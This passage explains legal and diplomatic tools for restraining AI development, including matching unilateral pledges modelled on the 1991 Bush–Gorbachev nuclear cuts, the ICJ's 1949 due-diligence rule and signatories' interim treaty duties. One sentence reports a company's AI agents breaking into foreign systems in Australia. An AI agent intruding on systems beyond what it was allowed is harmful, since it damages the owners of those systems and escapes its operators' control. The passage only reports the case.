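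Matching unilateral steps are the fastest way for two countries to agree. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The United States and China could pause AI training the same way if both were frightened enough. But the 1991 promises did not provide for inspections, and either country could have reversed them without breaking a treaty.

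States have some legal obligations even without an agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If the US government knew that an American company's AI agents were breaking into foreign systems, as one did in Australia, it would have to take reasonable steps to stop them. The injured country would then have grounds to demand a warning or an investigation. However, the rule does not limit how capable a model may be, and it would be of little use if the first serious harm were irreversible.

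Signing a treaty would also have some effect before it came into force. A state that has signed is generally expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, so a government could be in breach if one of its companies rushed to train a much larger model during that time. The government could escape this duty by announcing that it no longer intended to ratify. Even a non-binding list of warning signs might help, because a government that had accepted the list could not easily claim later that it hadn't known what the signs meant.
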